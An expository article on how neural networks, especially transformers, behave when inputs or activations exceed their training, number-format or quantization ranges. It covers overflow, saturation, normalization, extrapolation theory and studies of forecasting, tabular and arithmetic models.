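# How neural networks behave when values exceed the range they were trained on

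## What a value range is and why leaving it raises no error

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by repeated multiplication, addition and a few simple nonlinear functions. Training sets the multipliers, or weights, so that the outputs fit a large collection of examples. For each input, the network computes intermediate numbers, called activations, and then an output. The inputs, activations and outputs each stay within some range during training, but nothing keeps them there afterwards. A sensor may give a larger reading than any in the training data, a user may paste in a longer document, or an activation may come out a thousand times larger than its neighbours.

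When a value falls outside its expected limits, ordinary software often stops, but a neural network usually returns an output that looks like any other. A silent failure occurs when that output is wrong and comes with no error, warning or visible abnormality.

### Three ranges

A value-range violation is a value outside at least one of three ranges. The training range is the span of values (inputs, input lengths or activations) that occurred during training. The representable range is the span of magnitudes that a number format can store; in FP16, a common 16-bit format, the largest finite number is 65,504. The third range comes from quantization, which stores a model's numbers on a small set of levels, often 256 or 16, to save memory and time. This range is the span those levels cover. A factor called the quantization scale maps real values onto the levels. Engineers often choose the scale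 by calibration, which means they run sample data through the model, note how large the values get, and fit the levels to that span.

A value can fall outside one range but inside the others. Suppose an activation never exceeded 50 in training. A value of 900 is far outside its training range, but FP16 can still store it. Suppose another activation regularly reached 70,000 while the model trained in BF16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range than FP16. That value is ordinary for the model but too large if the model is run in FP16. Finally, suppose the first activation never exceeded 40 in the calibration sample and then reaches 48. This is within the training range and the format can store it, but the quantizer has no level for it and typically substitutes 40.

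The final answer may be right or wrong in any of these cases. Many working language models have a few activations several orders of magnitude larger than the rest in every prompt, and replacing 48 with 40 may make no difference that a user could notice. An unusual value, a value that the format cannot hold, and a wrong answer therefore each require separate evidence.

### The parts of a transformer

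Much of the research on these violations concerns the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Transformer designs differ in detail, so the description here follows the Llama family of open models, whose design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the Llama design used here.

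A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The longest context, in tokens, on which a model trained is its training window. A lookup table turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is typically a few thousand, and each coordinate of that vector is a channel. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Every block takes in a normalized copy of the vector and adds its own output to the original:

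$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))$$

The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. Blocks only add to it, so a very large number added by one block stays there until a later block adds its negative. Sun and colleagues observed this pattern in Llama and Qwen models, where the blocks in between added values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the extreme values already present.

RMSNorm is the normalization step. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper substitute for an older method, layer normalization, which also subtracts the mean. RMSNorm divides each entry by the root mean square of the whole vector and multiplies it by a learned gain $g_i$:

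$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\, g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}$$

In code a tiny constant, often 0.000001, goes under the root to prevent division by zero.

The attention block moves information between tokens. Learned matrices turn each normalized vector into a query, a key and a value vector. The attention logit $s_{ij}$ is the score between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

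$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The output for token $i$ is the average of the value vectors, weighted by $w_{ij}$. A mask sets the logits of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero, so each token uses only itself and earlier tokens. Many such units, called heads, run in parallel, and another matrix combines their outputs.

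The feed-forward block processes each token separately. In Llama models, it computes two linear functions of the normalized vector and passes one of them through SiLU, a smooth nonlinearity that is close to the identity for large positive numbers. It then multiplies the two results entry by entry and applies a last matrix. Because both factors depend on the same input, the block's output can grow with the square of that input. The output of the final layer goes through one more RMSNorm and then a matrix that produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

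### What a number format can hold

A floating-point number consists of a sign bit $S$, an exponent field $E$ and a mantissa field $M$ of $m$ bits. An ordinary ("normal") number has the value

$$(-1)^S \times 2^{E-\text{bias}} \times (1 + M/2^m)$$

where the bias is a fixed offset. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer steps. Names such as E4M3 state the split: four exponent bits and three mantissa bits.

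The figures below come from *Defined Formats*, the reference page of gfloat, a software library for number formats. They agree with the industry standards for the smallest formats. *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)* (Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues, 2023) defines the two FP8 formats, and *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Darvish Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) defines FP4 and a version of INT8.

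| Format | Largest finite value | Smallest positive value | Precision (bits) | Infinity | NaN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | about 3.40 × 10³⁸ | about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 24 | yes | yes |
| BF16 | about 3.39 × 10³⁸ | about 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 8 | yes | yes |
| FP16 | 65,504 | about 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 11 | yes | yes |
| FP8 E5M2 | 57,344 | about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | yes | yes |
| FP8 E4M3 | 448 | about 0.002 | 4 | no | yes |
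| FP4 E2M1 | 6 | 0.5 | 2 | no | no |
| INT8 | 127/64, about 1.98 | 1/64, about 0.016 | 8, in equal steps | no | no |

The INT8 row follows the microscaling standard, which divides the integers by 64, whereas a plain 8-bit integer goes up to 127 in steps of 1. In both cases, a quantization scale adjusts the range to fit the data. FP8 and FP4 are also scaled in practice, so their effective limit is the one in the table multiplied by the scale.

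With $p$ bits of precision, neighbouring floating-point values just above 1 lie $2^{1-p}$ apart, which is about 0.1% in FP16, 0.8% in BF16 and 12.5% in E4M3. FP4 has only seven positive values: 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. BF16 has the same eight exponent bits as FP32 and therefore almost the same range, but with coarse steps. FP16 has finer steps than BF16 but a narrow range. Qiu and Yao (2025) note in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* that this narrow range often turns gradients (the quantities used to update each weight) into zeros during training.

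Overflow occurs when a result is too large for the format. In FP32, BF16 and FP16, the result usually becomes infinity, a special code with its own arithmetic rules. Underflow occurs when a result is too close to zero for the format to represent, so it becomes zero. The smallest values in the table are subnormal numbers, which fill the gap between zero and the smallest normal number at reduced precision. Some hardware and compiler settings replace subnormals with zero for speed, which raises the smallest usable value (in FP16, from about 0.00000006 to about 0.00006).

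NaN, short for "not a number", marks an undefined result. NVIDIA's *Floating-Point Computation*, a chapter of its programming guide for graphics processors, lists 0/0 and infinity minus infinity as typical causes, and infinity times zero is another. Arithmetic on a NaN yields a NaN, so a single one tends to spread until the output is visibly broken. Infinity is less persistent, because dividing a finite number by it gives an ordinary zero. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with a NaN is false, so a check for values above some limit never catches it.

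Instead of producing infinity, a conversion can saturate, which means it replaces an out-of-range value with the largest one the format allows and keeps the sign. Micikevicius and colleagues require every implementation of FP8 conversion to offer both a saturating and a non-saturating mode. With no scale applied, the number 1,000 rounds to 1,024 in E5M2 but is out of range in E4M3, where it becomes 448 in saturating mode and NaN in non-saturating mode. E4M3 deliberately has no infinity. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) explains that E5M2 keeps the conventional special values, while the other small formats give up those codes to extend their range. This extends E4M3's range by one more power of two. FP4 and INT8 have no code for either infinity or NaN, and clamping to the maximum is the only overflow behaviour that Darvish Rouhani and colleagues require every implementation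 to support.

### Why violations are silent

A network raises no error when a value leaves its training range because it has an output for every input. Each step multiplies, adds or applies a function that accepts any real number, and no step compares its input with the values seen in training. Such a comparison would be difficult because a finished model normally consists of weights and a short configuration file. The file may state the training window, but neither it nor the weights record how large each activation got during training.

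An abnormality may not show after softmax, because softmax turns any finite logits into a valid probability distribution, however far they lie from anything in training. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a thousand to all three leaves the weights unchanged, and multiplying all three by a hundred makes the weights 1, 0 and 0 to any practical precision. Softmax is also the last step of the whole network, so the next-token probabilities always look well formed too. The exponentials could overflow, as $e^{89}$ already exceeds the FP32 limit, but implementations subtract the largest logit first, which keeps every exponential at or below one without changing the result mathematically. The flash attention algorithm, which most large models use for speed, keeps a running maximum for this purpose, as Qiu and Yao describe. A NaN still breaks softmax, and so does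 a logit of plus infinity, because the subtraction then yields infinity minus infinity.

Normalization hides magnitude in a similar way. Zhang and Sennrich prove that RMSNorm's output does not depend on the scale of its input. For any positive factor $\alpha$, $\mathrm{RMS}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, so the factor cancels between numerator and denominator. A residual stream scaled to a thousand times its normal size therefore gives the next block the same input as the unscaled one. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* presents this invariance as an advantage because it stabilizes training, which it does. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes the output of RMSNorm geometrically, as always lying on an ellipsoid that depends only on the trained gains. If $z$ is the output and no gain is zero, then $\sum_i (z_i/g_i)^2 = d$ for every nonzero input,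 apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the denominator.

RMSNorm's output stays the same when the whole vector is scaled, but it changes when one entry grows relative to the others. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, all equal to 1, and all gains are 1. RmsNorm leaves this vector unchanged. If one entry rises to 1,000, the root mean square becomes about 15.7. After normalization, the large entry is about 64, the maximum possible for a vector of this length (the square root of 4,096), and the other 4,095 entries shrink from 1 to about 0.06. Most of the original information reaches the next block as very small values, but the root mean square of the normalized vector is still 1, so its overall magnitude doesn't reveal the change.

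Saturating formats make an out-of-range value harder to detect because they replace it with a valid finite number. In an 8-bit format with a maximum of 448, a value of 1,000 is stored with the same bits as a true 448. Saturation can also erase evidence of an earlier overflow. Under the FP8 standard, conversion in saturating mode turns an infinity into the maximum finite value. ONNX's *Float stored in 8 bits*, the documentation of a widely used exchange format for models, lists the same rule for standard E4M3 and E5M2. An overflow that appeared as an infinity in 16 bits therefore becomes an ordinary number in 8. A NaN remains a NaN when converted to FP8, but for FP4 and INT8 the microscaling standard leaves the result to the implementation.

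Hardware could in principle provide the missing error signal. The IEEE 754 standard, which governs floating-point arithmetic on nearly all computers, defines status flags that record an overflow or an invalid operation even when the program continues. But NVIDIA states that its GPUs have no mechanism to detect floating-point exceptions and return the default result instead. The FP8 standard likewise requires neither exception handling nor status flags during conversion.

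The software around a model can have the same weakness. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes eleven silent defects in a system that combined several detectors of AI-generated images. In nine of these, the software reported a failure as a value in the normal output range. For instance, each detector originally returned 0.0 when it could not decode an image, but 0.0 was also a legitimate score. The paper uses these defects to show that such faults exist and does not estimate how common they are.

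### A worked example: RMSNorm in FP16

An overflow can disappear within a single step. For example, suppose a vector has entries 300, 3, −4 and 5, and all gains equal 1. The squares are 90,000, 9, 16 and 25, their mean is 22,512.5, and the root mean square is about 150. Dividing each entry by the root mean square gives the correct output, which is about 2.00, 0.02, −0.027 and 0.033.

When every operation runs in FP16, all four entries are far below the limit of 65,504, but the square of the first is 90,000, which overflows to infinity. The sum, the mean and its square root are then infinite too. Dividing each finite entry by infinity gives zero, so the output is 0, 0, 0, 0. No NaN appears, because that would require an infinite entry in the vector itself. A check for NaN or infinity on the input and output of this step would find nothing, because only the intermediate values are infinite.

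The effect of a normalization step that outputs zeros depends on where it sits in the network. Without added constants (biases), a feed-forward block that receives zeros returns zeros, so it adds nothing to the residual stream for that token. In an attention block, a zero query makes every logit zero, and softmax spreads the weight equally over all the tokens the block may draw on. If the step is the last normalization before the vocabulary scores, every token in the vocabulary would get the same probability. All three results are arithmetically valid.

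Any entry of 256 or more has a square beyond the FP16 limit, and the sum can overflow even when every entry is smaller. For example, the squares of 4,096 entries of size 5 add up to 102,400. Implementations therefore normally compute this step in FP32, which can hold the square of even the largest FP16 entry (about 4.3 billion), and then convert the result back. The code of vLLM, an engine for running language models, converts the vector to FP32 before squaring it, as does the RMSNorm in PyTorch's torchtune library. A comment in the version from the chip maker Cerebras reads "layer norm should always be calculated in float32".

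FP32 has the same weakness at much larger values. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) gives the example of a vector with two entries of 10²⁰. Its length is about 1.41 × 10²⁰, well within the range of FP32, but computing it in FP32 gives infinity because the squares of the entries overflow. The same page warns that finite inputs near a format's limits may give a finite result on one kind of hardware and infinity or NaN on another.

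## What networks compute on inputs larger than any in training

An input can lie far outside the training range while every number inside the network stays within the range of its number format. The arithmetic is then still correct, and the output depends on how the learned function extends beyond the training data. For a small network, we can work this out exactly with a few lines of algebra.

### Straight lines and plateaus

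ReLU is a common nonlinearity that returns $\max(0, z)$, so it passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with a single input $x$ and one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU units computes

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \max(0,\; w_i x + b_i)$$

In a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer of $n$ units, unit $i$ computes $\max(0, w_i x + b_i)$, which is zero on one side of $x = -b_i/w_i$ and a sloping straight line on the other. The output is the sum of these units weighted by $a_i$, so it is piecewise linear with at most $n$ bends. Beyond the last bend no unit switches on or off, so the output continues as a straight line whose slope is the sum of $a_i w_i$ over the units that are on. Deeper ReLU networks with many inputs similarly divide the input space into regions, the outermost of which are unbounded, and apply one linear map plus a constant in each.

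*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the function $x^2$ and training inputs between −3 and 3. A ReLU network fits the curve in that range with short straight pieces. If the last piece has slope 6, the slope of the curve at 3, it continues beyond 3 as the line $6x - 9$. At 3.3 this line gives 10.8 and the true value is 10.89, so the error is small when an input is slightly out of range. At 6 the network returns 27 instead of 36. At 30 it returns 171 instead of 900, though 171 does not look abnormal.

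More training data inside the range improves the fit there but cannot correct the network's output outside it. Rocha and colleagues fitted networks with at most twelve bends to 5, 10, 25 and 150 points. As the number of points grew, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends the network used rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the gain came from placing the bends better. No training point lay beyond 3, so nothing in the data made the network bend there to follow the curve.

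Units that use tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, behave differently. For a large enough $x$, every unit with a nonzero weight sits at one of its two limits, so the output approaches a constant:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} f(x) = c + \sum_{i} a_i\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$$

The training data do not directly determine the height of this plateau. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs follow the same S shape between 0 and 1, on the $x^2$ task. The network's output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although no training value exceeded 9.

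GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in many transformers, is nearly flat for large negative inputs and nearly linear for large positive ones. The output of a GELU network trained to fit $x^2$ still grew in both directions, because fitting $x^2$ usually requires some units that grow as $x$ increases and others that grow as $x$ decreases. At 200 and −200 the network returned about 1,100 and 1,180, where the true value is 40,000. Of 15 such networks, 14 grew in both directions. SiLU, the nonlinearity in Llama's feed-forward blocks, has a similar shape.

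A straight continuation is sometimes right. A ReLU network trained on the absolute value $|x|$, over an interval that contains the corner at zero, extrapolates with almost no error because the true function also consists of straight pieces. Rocha and colleagues argue that for this kind of success, the network must be able to represent the true function exactly and the data must be sufficient to identify it. A network may be able to represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if it is trained on only three of them, it has no data on where the other 47 lie. Rocha and colleagues generalize this into a claim that a model works outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process behind the data. Their small experiments cannot establish so strong a claim, and the example at 3.3 shows that an approximation can remain useful for a short distance.

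### Confidence, linearity and reversion to a constant

Hein and colleagues showed in 2019 that ReLU classifiers can assign arbitrarily high confidence to inputs far from the training data. Rocha and colleagues attribute this to the unbounded outer regions. Along a straight path outward, each class's score eventually changes linearly, so the gap between the two highest scores usually grows in proportion to distance. Suppose there are two classes and the gap is 0.05 times the distance. Softmax then gives the leading class a probability of 0.73 at distance 20 and 0.99995 at distance 200.

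In 2020 Xu and colleagues proved that ReLU networks trained by gradient descent approach linear functions along every direction from the origin. These networks therefore fail on most nonlinear targets outside the training range, but they can learn linear ones if the training data are diverse enough.

Kang and colleagues reported an apparently opposite result in 2023. Across eight datasets, the predictions of convolutional networks and transformers drifted towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the single prediction that minimizes average loss on the training set, which for squared error is the average target. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to the setting. The inputs in Kang's study had many dimensions, normalization layers limit activations, and softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. A network with few inputs, no normalization and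 an unrestricted numerical output lacks these limits, so its predictions diverge. Rocha and colleagues consider the drift to a constant more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible, middling prediction arouses less suspicion than a huge one.

Another line of theory describes a trained network's output as a weighted sum over its training examples. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend a formula of this kind, which Pedro Domingos introduced in 2020, to the randomized training methods in common use. Each training example contributes according to the network's error on it during training and to its similarity with the new input. A function called a kernel measures that similarity:

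$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

Here $\nabla_\theta f$ is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Two inputs are similar if a small change to the weights moves both outputs in the same direction, even if the inputs are far apart. In the one-layer formula above, the derivative with respect to $w_i$ is $a_i x$ for every unit that is on. The kernel therefore grows with the size of the input, and the output can too.

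### What a single LayerNorm guarantees

Layer normalization (LayerNorm), the older relative of RMSNorm, stops this growth because it too divides out the scale of its input. When $x$ becomes a thousand times larger, the derivatives with respect to the weights before the LayerNorm gain a factor of a thousand from $x$ and lose it again in the division. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, turn this into theorems about infinitely wide networks. In that limit the kernel, written $\Theta$, stays fixed during training. The prediction of a fully trained network, averaged over random starting weights, is then

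$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\,Y$$

where $X$ holds the training inputs and $Y$ the training targets.

For fully connected networks without LayerNorm, Ziomek and colleagues prove that some finite training set makes this average prediction unbounded. Their proof uses training inputs that all point in broadly similar directions, so that the growing contributions cannot cancel everywhere. With one LayerNorm anywhere in the network, $\Theta(x,x)$ never exceeds some constant $C$, and the average prediction is bounded for every training set and every input. Standard inequalities give a bound for $N$ training examples:

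$$|\mathbb{E}[f(x)]| \le \frac{N\,C\,\max|y|}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Theta(X,X)$. (The paper prints a square root over $C\max|y|/\lambda_{\min}$. That cannot hold in general, because doubling every target doubles the prediction.) The bound is finite but very loose. Since $\lambda_{\min}$ is never larger than $C$, the limit is at least $N$ times the largest target. With 10,000 examples and targets up to 10, it permits predictions of 100,000 or more.

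The theorem also assumes that the network is infinitely wide and fully connected, that gradient descent minimizes squared error until it converges, and that $\lambda_{\min}$ is above zero. It describes an average over random starting weights, so it does not guarantee how any particular trained network behaves. The main theorem covers ReLU and similar activation functions. An extension covers almost all popular activation functions, as well as other architectures that begin with a linear layer followed by LayerNorm. The paper does not state the result for RMSNorm.

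Ziomek and colleagues also prove that the guarantee does not hold for every weight setting that minimizes the training loss. Some of these settings give arbitrarily large outputs even with LayerNorm. One can still compute a bound for a given network from its weights, but no single bound covers every such setting, because settings that fit the data equally well may contain weights of any size. The theorem therefore relies on gradient descent from a random start to exclude the extreme settings.

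Tests on finite networks agreed with the theory. The tests used networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, trained on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, with five random starts each. Networks without LayerNorm continued the trend from the edge of the training data, while the outputs of networks with LayerNorm soon levelled off, regardless of where the LayerNorm was placed.

If the true function is $y = x$, continuing the trend is correct, and a network whose output levels off at 12 has an error of 988 at an input of 1,000. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a stable extrapolation need not be correct and that LayerNorm does not solve the problem.

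Levelling off can still be the better choice on real data. In a test on 45,730 protein structures, networks with and without LayerNorm were compared with XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method. The models were trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and had to predict a structural measure for larger ones. On proteins within the training range, they all had an $R^2$ between 0.58 and 0.61, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for always predicting the average. On the larger proteins, $R^2$ was 0.50 with LayerNorm, 0.31 without it, and 0.27 for XGBoost. LayerNorm therefore prevented part of the drop in $R^2$, but errors still grew with protein size.

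In another experiment, networks predicted people's ages from photographs after training on all but one ethnicity category. With LayerNorm before the first hidden layer, $R^2$ was 0.68 on the categories seen in training and 0.47 on the omitted one. With LayerNorm before every hidden layer, the scores were 0.66 and 0.42. Networks without LayerNorm did worse on the omitted category. This experiment changes who is in the photographs rather than the size of the input values, so it is only indirect evidence about how networks behave outside their training range.

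### Why the training data cannot settle the continuation

Training data from a limited range are compatible with many functions that differ outside it. The polynomial

$$x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}$$

is almost identical to $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. At $\pi$ the two differ by less than 0.01. At $3\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, use this pair to study what determines a model's choice.

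Researchers have proved a limit on any test that uses only data from inside the range to choose between two candidate functions. Suppose the candidates have a root-mean-square difference of $\varepsilon$ inside the range, and the test uses $n$ measurements with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For at least one of the candidates, when that candidate is the true function, the test picks it with probability at most $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon/(2\sigma))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $n = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, this is 69%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers acknowledge that the limit is weak when noise is low, but their experiments show that models can choose badly even without noise.

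In the sine experiment, each model received noise-free values of $\sin x$ for $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ and had to predict the values from $\pi$ to $3\pi$. The input was either the raw number $x$ or Fourier features, here the pair $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. The models were a tanh network with five hidden layers and two models with fixed, pre-trained weights: TimesFM, which forecasts time series, and TabPFN, which predicts a column of a table from example rows. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average size of the true values. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 100%.

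| Model | Error with raw $x$ | Error with $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ |
|---|---|---|
| tanh network | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

Inside the training range, the tanh network's error was 0.3% with either input. The Fourier features help because they map every $x$ to a point on a circle. An input of $2.5\pi$ lands on the same point as $0.5\pi$, which is in the training data, so the model no longer has to extrapolate. The features also include $\sin x$, which is the target itself. The experiment shows that the results depend heavily on the choice of features, but not that a network can find the right ones.

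TimesFM's low error with raw input reflects a similar built-in bias. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it values from the polynomial, it still continued them as a sine wave.

A wrong choice of features can go unnoticed if the network is tested only within its training range. In a separate set of periodic tasks, using Fourier features with a frequency 10% too low raised the error outside the range from 0.008 to 0.258. Inside the range, the error was 0.004, lower than the 0.008 of the correct features. A better check is to hold out a strip of data just beyond the range used for fitting and choose the features that predict it best. In 300 trials, this check always selected the Fourier features, whereas ordinary cross-validation, which tests on data from within the range, selected them 81.3% of the time. Holding out this strip requires some data from near the boundary.

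Taking logarithms of large numbers, a common practice, narrows the gap between the training range and larger values but doesn't remove it. Aguilar and colleagues tested this on planets from NASA's exoplanet archive. They trained models to predict orbital periods on 1,881 planets within 0.5 astronomical units of their star, then tested them on 481 planets farther out. Kepler's third law makes the period proportional to $a^{1.5}M^{-0.5}$, where $a$ is the distance and $M$ the mass of the star, so the logarithm of the period is a linear function of the logarithms of $a$ and $M$. A neural network had an error of 79.0% on the raw numbers and 60.9% on their logarithms. Ordinary linear regression on the logarithms had an error of only 3.8%, because a linear model continues the same straight-line relation beyond the training range.

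### Scaling in forecasting and tabular models

Pre-trained forecasting models receive series that range from fractions to millions, so they usually rescale each one. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) describes how Chronos, a forecasting model from Amazon, does this. Chronos divides the values by $s$, the mean absolute value of the history it receives, and then assigns each result to a bin. By default the bins cover roughly $-15s$ to $15s$, and the input saturates because the model treats any value outside this range as the nearest end value. Forecasts are limited to the same range, so if $s$ is 10, no forecast can exceed about 150.

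A single extreme reading can cause two problems at once, neither of which produces an error message. Suppose a history contains 99 values of 1 and one of 10,000, and there are 4,001 bins. The mean absolute value is about 101, so the extreme reading becomes about 1,515. The bins now lie about 0.76 apart, so the model can no longer distinguish small changes among the ordinary values.

Scaling also affects what a model learns. *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) notes that two other forecasting models, GTT and LightGTS, are trained on errors in the original units, so series with large values dominate training. Chronos avoids this because its training errors are computed on the scaled bins.

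After a series is scaled, its absolute size matters less than how far its future departs from its past, so rapid growth is hard to forecast. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang et al., 2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on simple artificial series and found that all three reacted too weakly to exponential growth. The paper measured how strongly the forecasts damped the movement of the true series, where 1 is ideal and higher values mean more damping. Over trend and periodic series, the averages were 1.90 for Chronos-2, 1.88 for Toto and 2.20 for Moirai.

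Further training on exponential series improved several of Chronos-2's error measures by more than half, with input scaling still in place. The weakness therefore probably comes partly from the earlier training data, though input scaling may also contribute. Further training on all the test patterns together brought only small gains.

Predicting values in a table raises a similar problem when the correct answer is larger than any in the examples. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 114 mathematical word problems into tables whose last column a program computes exactly from the others. They gave each model the rows with smaller answers and asked it to predict the answers in the top fifth. Methods built from decision trees cannot return a number above the largest training answer, and they got at most 0.2% of these rows right on the 100 school-level problems.

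TabPFN v2.5 followed the trend much better on those problems, with a median $R^2$ of 0.76. But after rounding, only 7.8% of its answers were exactly right, compared with 39.5% when the test rows came from the same range as the examples. Increasing the table from 128 to 2,048 rows raised the 7.8% by only 0.4 points. The examples usually contained enough information, since PySR, a program that searches for formulas, got 76.1% of the larger answers exactly right from the same rows.

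These results seem to conflict with those of Aguilar and colleagues, who found that TabPFN's predictions stayed within the range of the training answers when it extrapolated $x^2$ from inputs of 1 to 2 up to inputs of 10. But the tasks differ, because in *TabularMath* most test rows had every main input inside its training range and only the answer fell outside its range. The model version also matters, since TabPFN v2 had a median $R^2$ of −1.34 on the same larger answers.

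### Encoding a number as a single vector

An encoding called xVal gives a language model each number as one vector instead of a string of digits, by multiplying a learned vector by the number. Normalization then removes most of the difference between, say, 3,000 and 3,000,000 times that vector. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* that xVal must therefore scale all numbers to fit between −5 and 5, which leaves little precision when the numbers span a wide range.

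Fourier encodings avoid this by representing a number through sines and cosines with different periods, which keeps the length of the vector constant. Beyond the longest period, however, different numbers can have the same sines and cosines. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses periods from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{12}$ and adds a term for the logarithm of the number. The encodings of $3\times10^{12}+7$ and $4\times10^{12}+7$ differ only in this term, which is 12.48 for the first and 12.60 for the second.

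Kreitner and colleagues propose encoding each number as the 64 bits of its standard double-precision representation, with each bit as a separate coordinate. This covers magnitudes up to about $1.8\times10^{308}$, and the coordinates are always −1 or 1. Small language models with this encoding performed basic arithmetic almost perfectly, but the training and test numbers came from the same range, so the experiments did not test extrapolation.

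When inputs are encoded in binary, numbers outside the training range can also produce new combinations of familiar bits. In *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (2025), a network learned periodic functions from the binary digits of inputs below 0.7, then had to extend them to inputs up to 1. Every input from 0.75 upwards begins with two ones after the binary point, a pattern that never occurred in training. The paper reports successful extrapolation with this encoding, but its comparison with raw numerical input is weak evidence because the network given raw input could not fit even the training data.

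### Numbers with more digits

Most language models read numbers as text, in tokens of one or more digits. A larger number has more tokens but no larger values, so the input goes out of range in length and layout, not magnitude. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) tested layout separately from magnitude. A very small transformer trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 got 92% of them exactly right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra leading zero, as in 049+007 instead of 49+07, accuracy fell to 0.08%. The numbers were no larger, but their digits were in new positions, which the model represents through its position encoding.

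Adding the new layout to the training data raised accuracy on these rewritten sums to 44%, but the model still failed on true three-digit sums. No answer in training exceeded 198, so the hundreds digit was always 0 or 1 and only recorded a carry. The model continued to treat it as a carry. Adding examples aimed at each remaining error helped, and in a somewhat larger model the last such addition raised accuracy on the hardest three-digit sums from 66% to 82%.

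Large models also lose accuracy when adding long numbers, but the cause is less clear. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial models on 100 additions at each length from 1 to 100 digits, asking only for the answer. Accuracy fell with length for Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other models without code execution. Most errors came from misaligning the two numbers or mishandling a carry when a column added up to 9 or 10. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, which matches how its tokenizer groups digits.

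A constant error rate on borderline carries would produce much the same decline. About a fifth of columns in a random sum involve one of these carries. If a model gets 1% of them wrong, it will answer about 98% of 10-digit sums correctly and about 82% of 100-digit sums. Bie and colleagues found that several models roughly followed this pattern. Since the lengths of the numbers in the training data are unknown, the experiment cannot show whether the models had left their training range. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did much better, and its remaining errors occurred when it either did not run code or miscopied the result.

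Some specialized networks can handle numbers far longer than those in training. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained a small network to add by moving over a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The network learned from complete records of the procedure for numbers of at most three digits. In spot checks, it made no errors on numbers of up to 2,450 decimal digits, the point at which the hardware ran out of memory. The checks used random numbers and the kind that had proved hardest, numbers that repeat one digit.

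Wei (2026) obtained a similar result for multiplication in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*. Wei placed the products of individual bits on a two-dimensional grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network multiplied every tested pair correctly, up to 4,096 bits. Under the exact update rule, no cell holds a value above 3, however long the numbers are. Longer numbers need more cells and steps, but the values at each step stay within the range seen in training. Rounding after every step also prevents small errors from accumulating.

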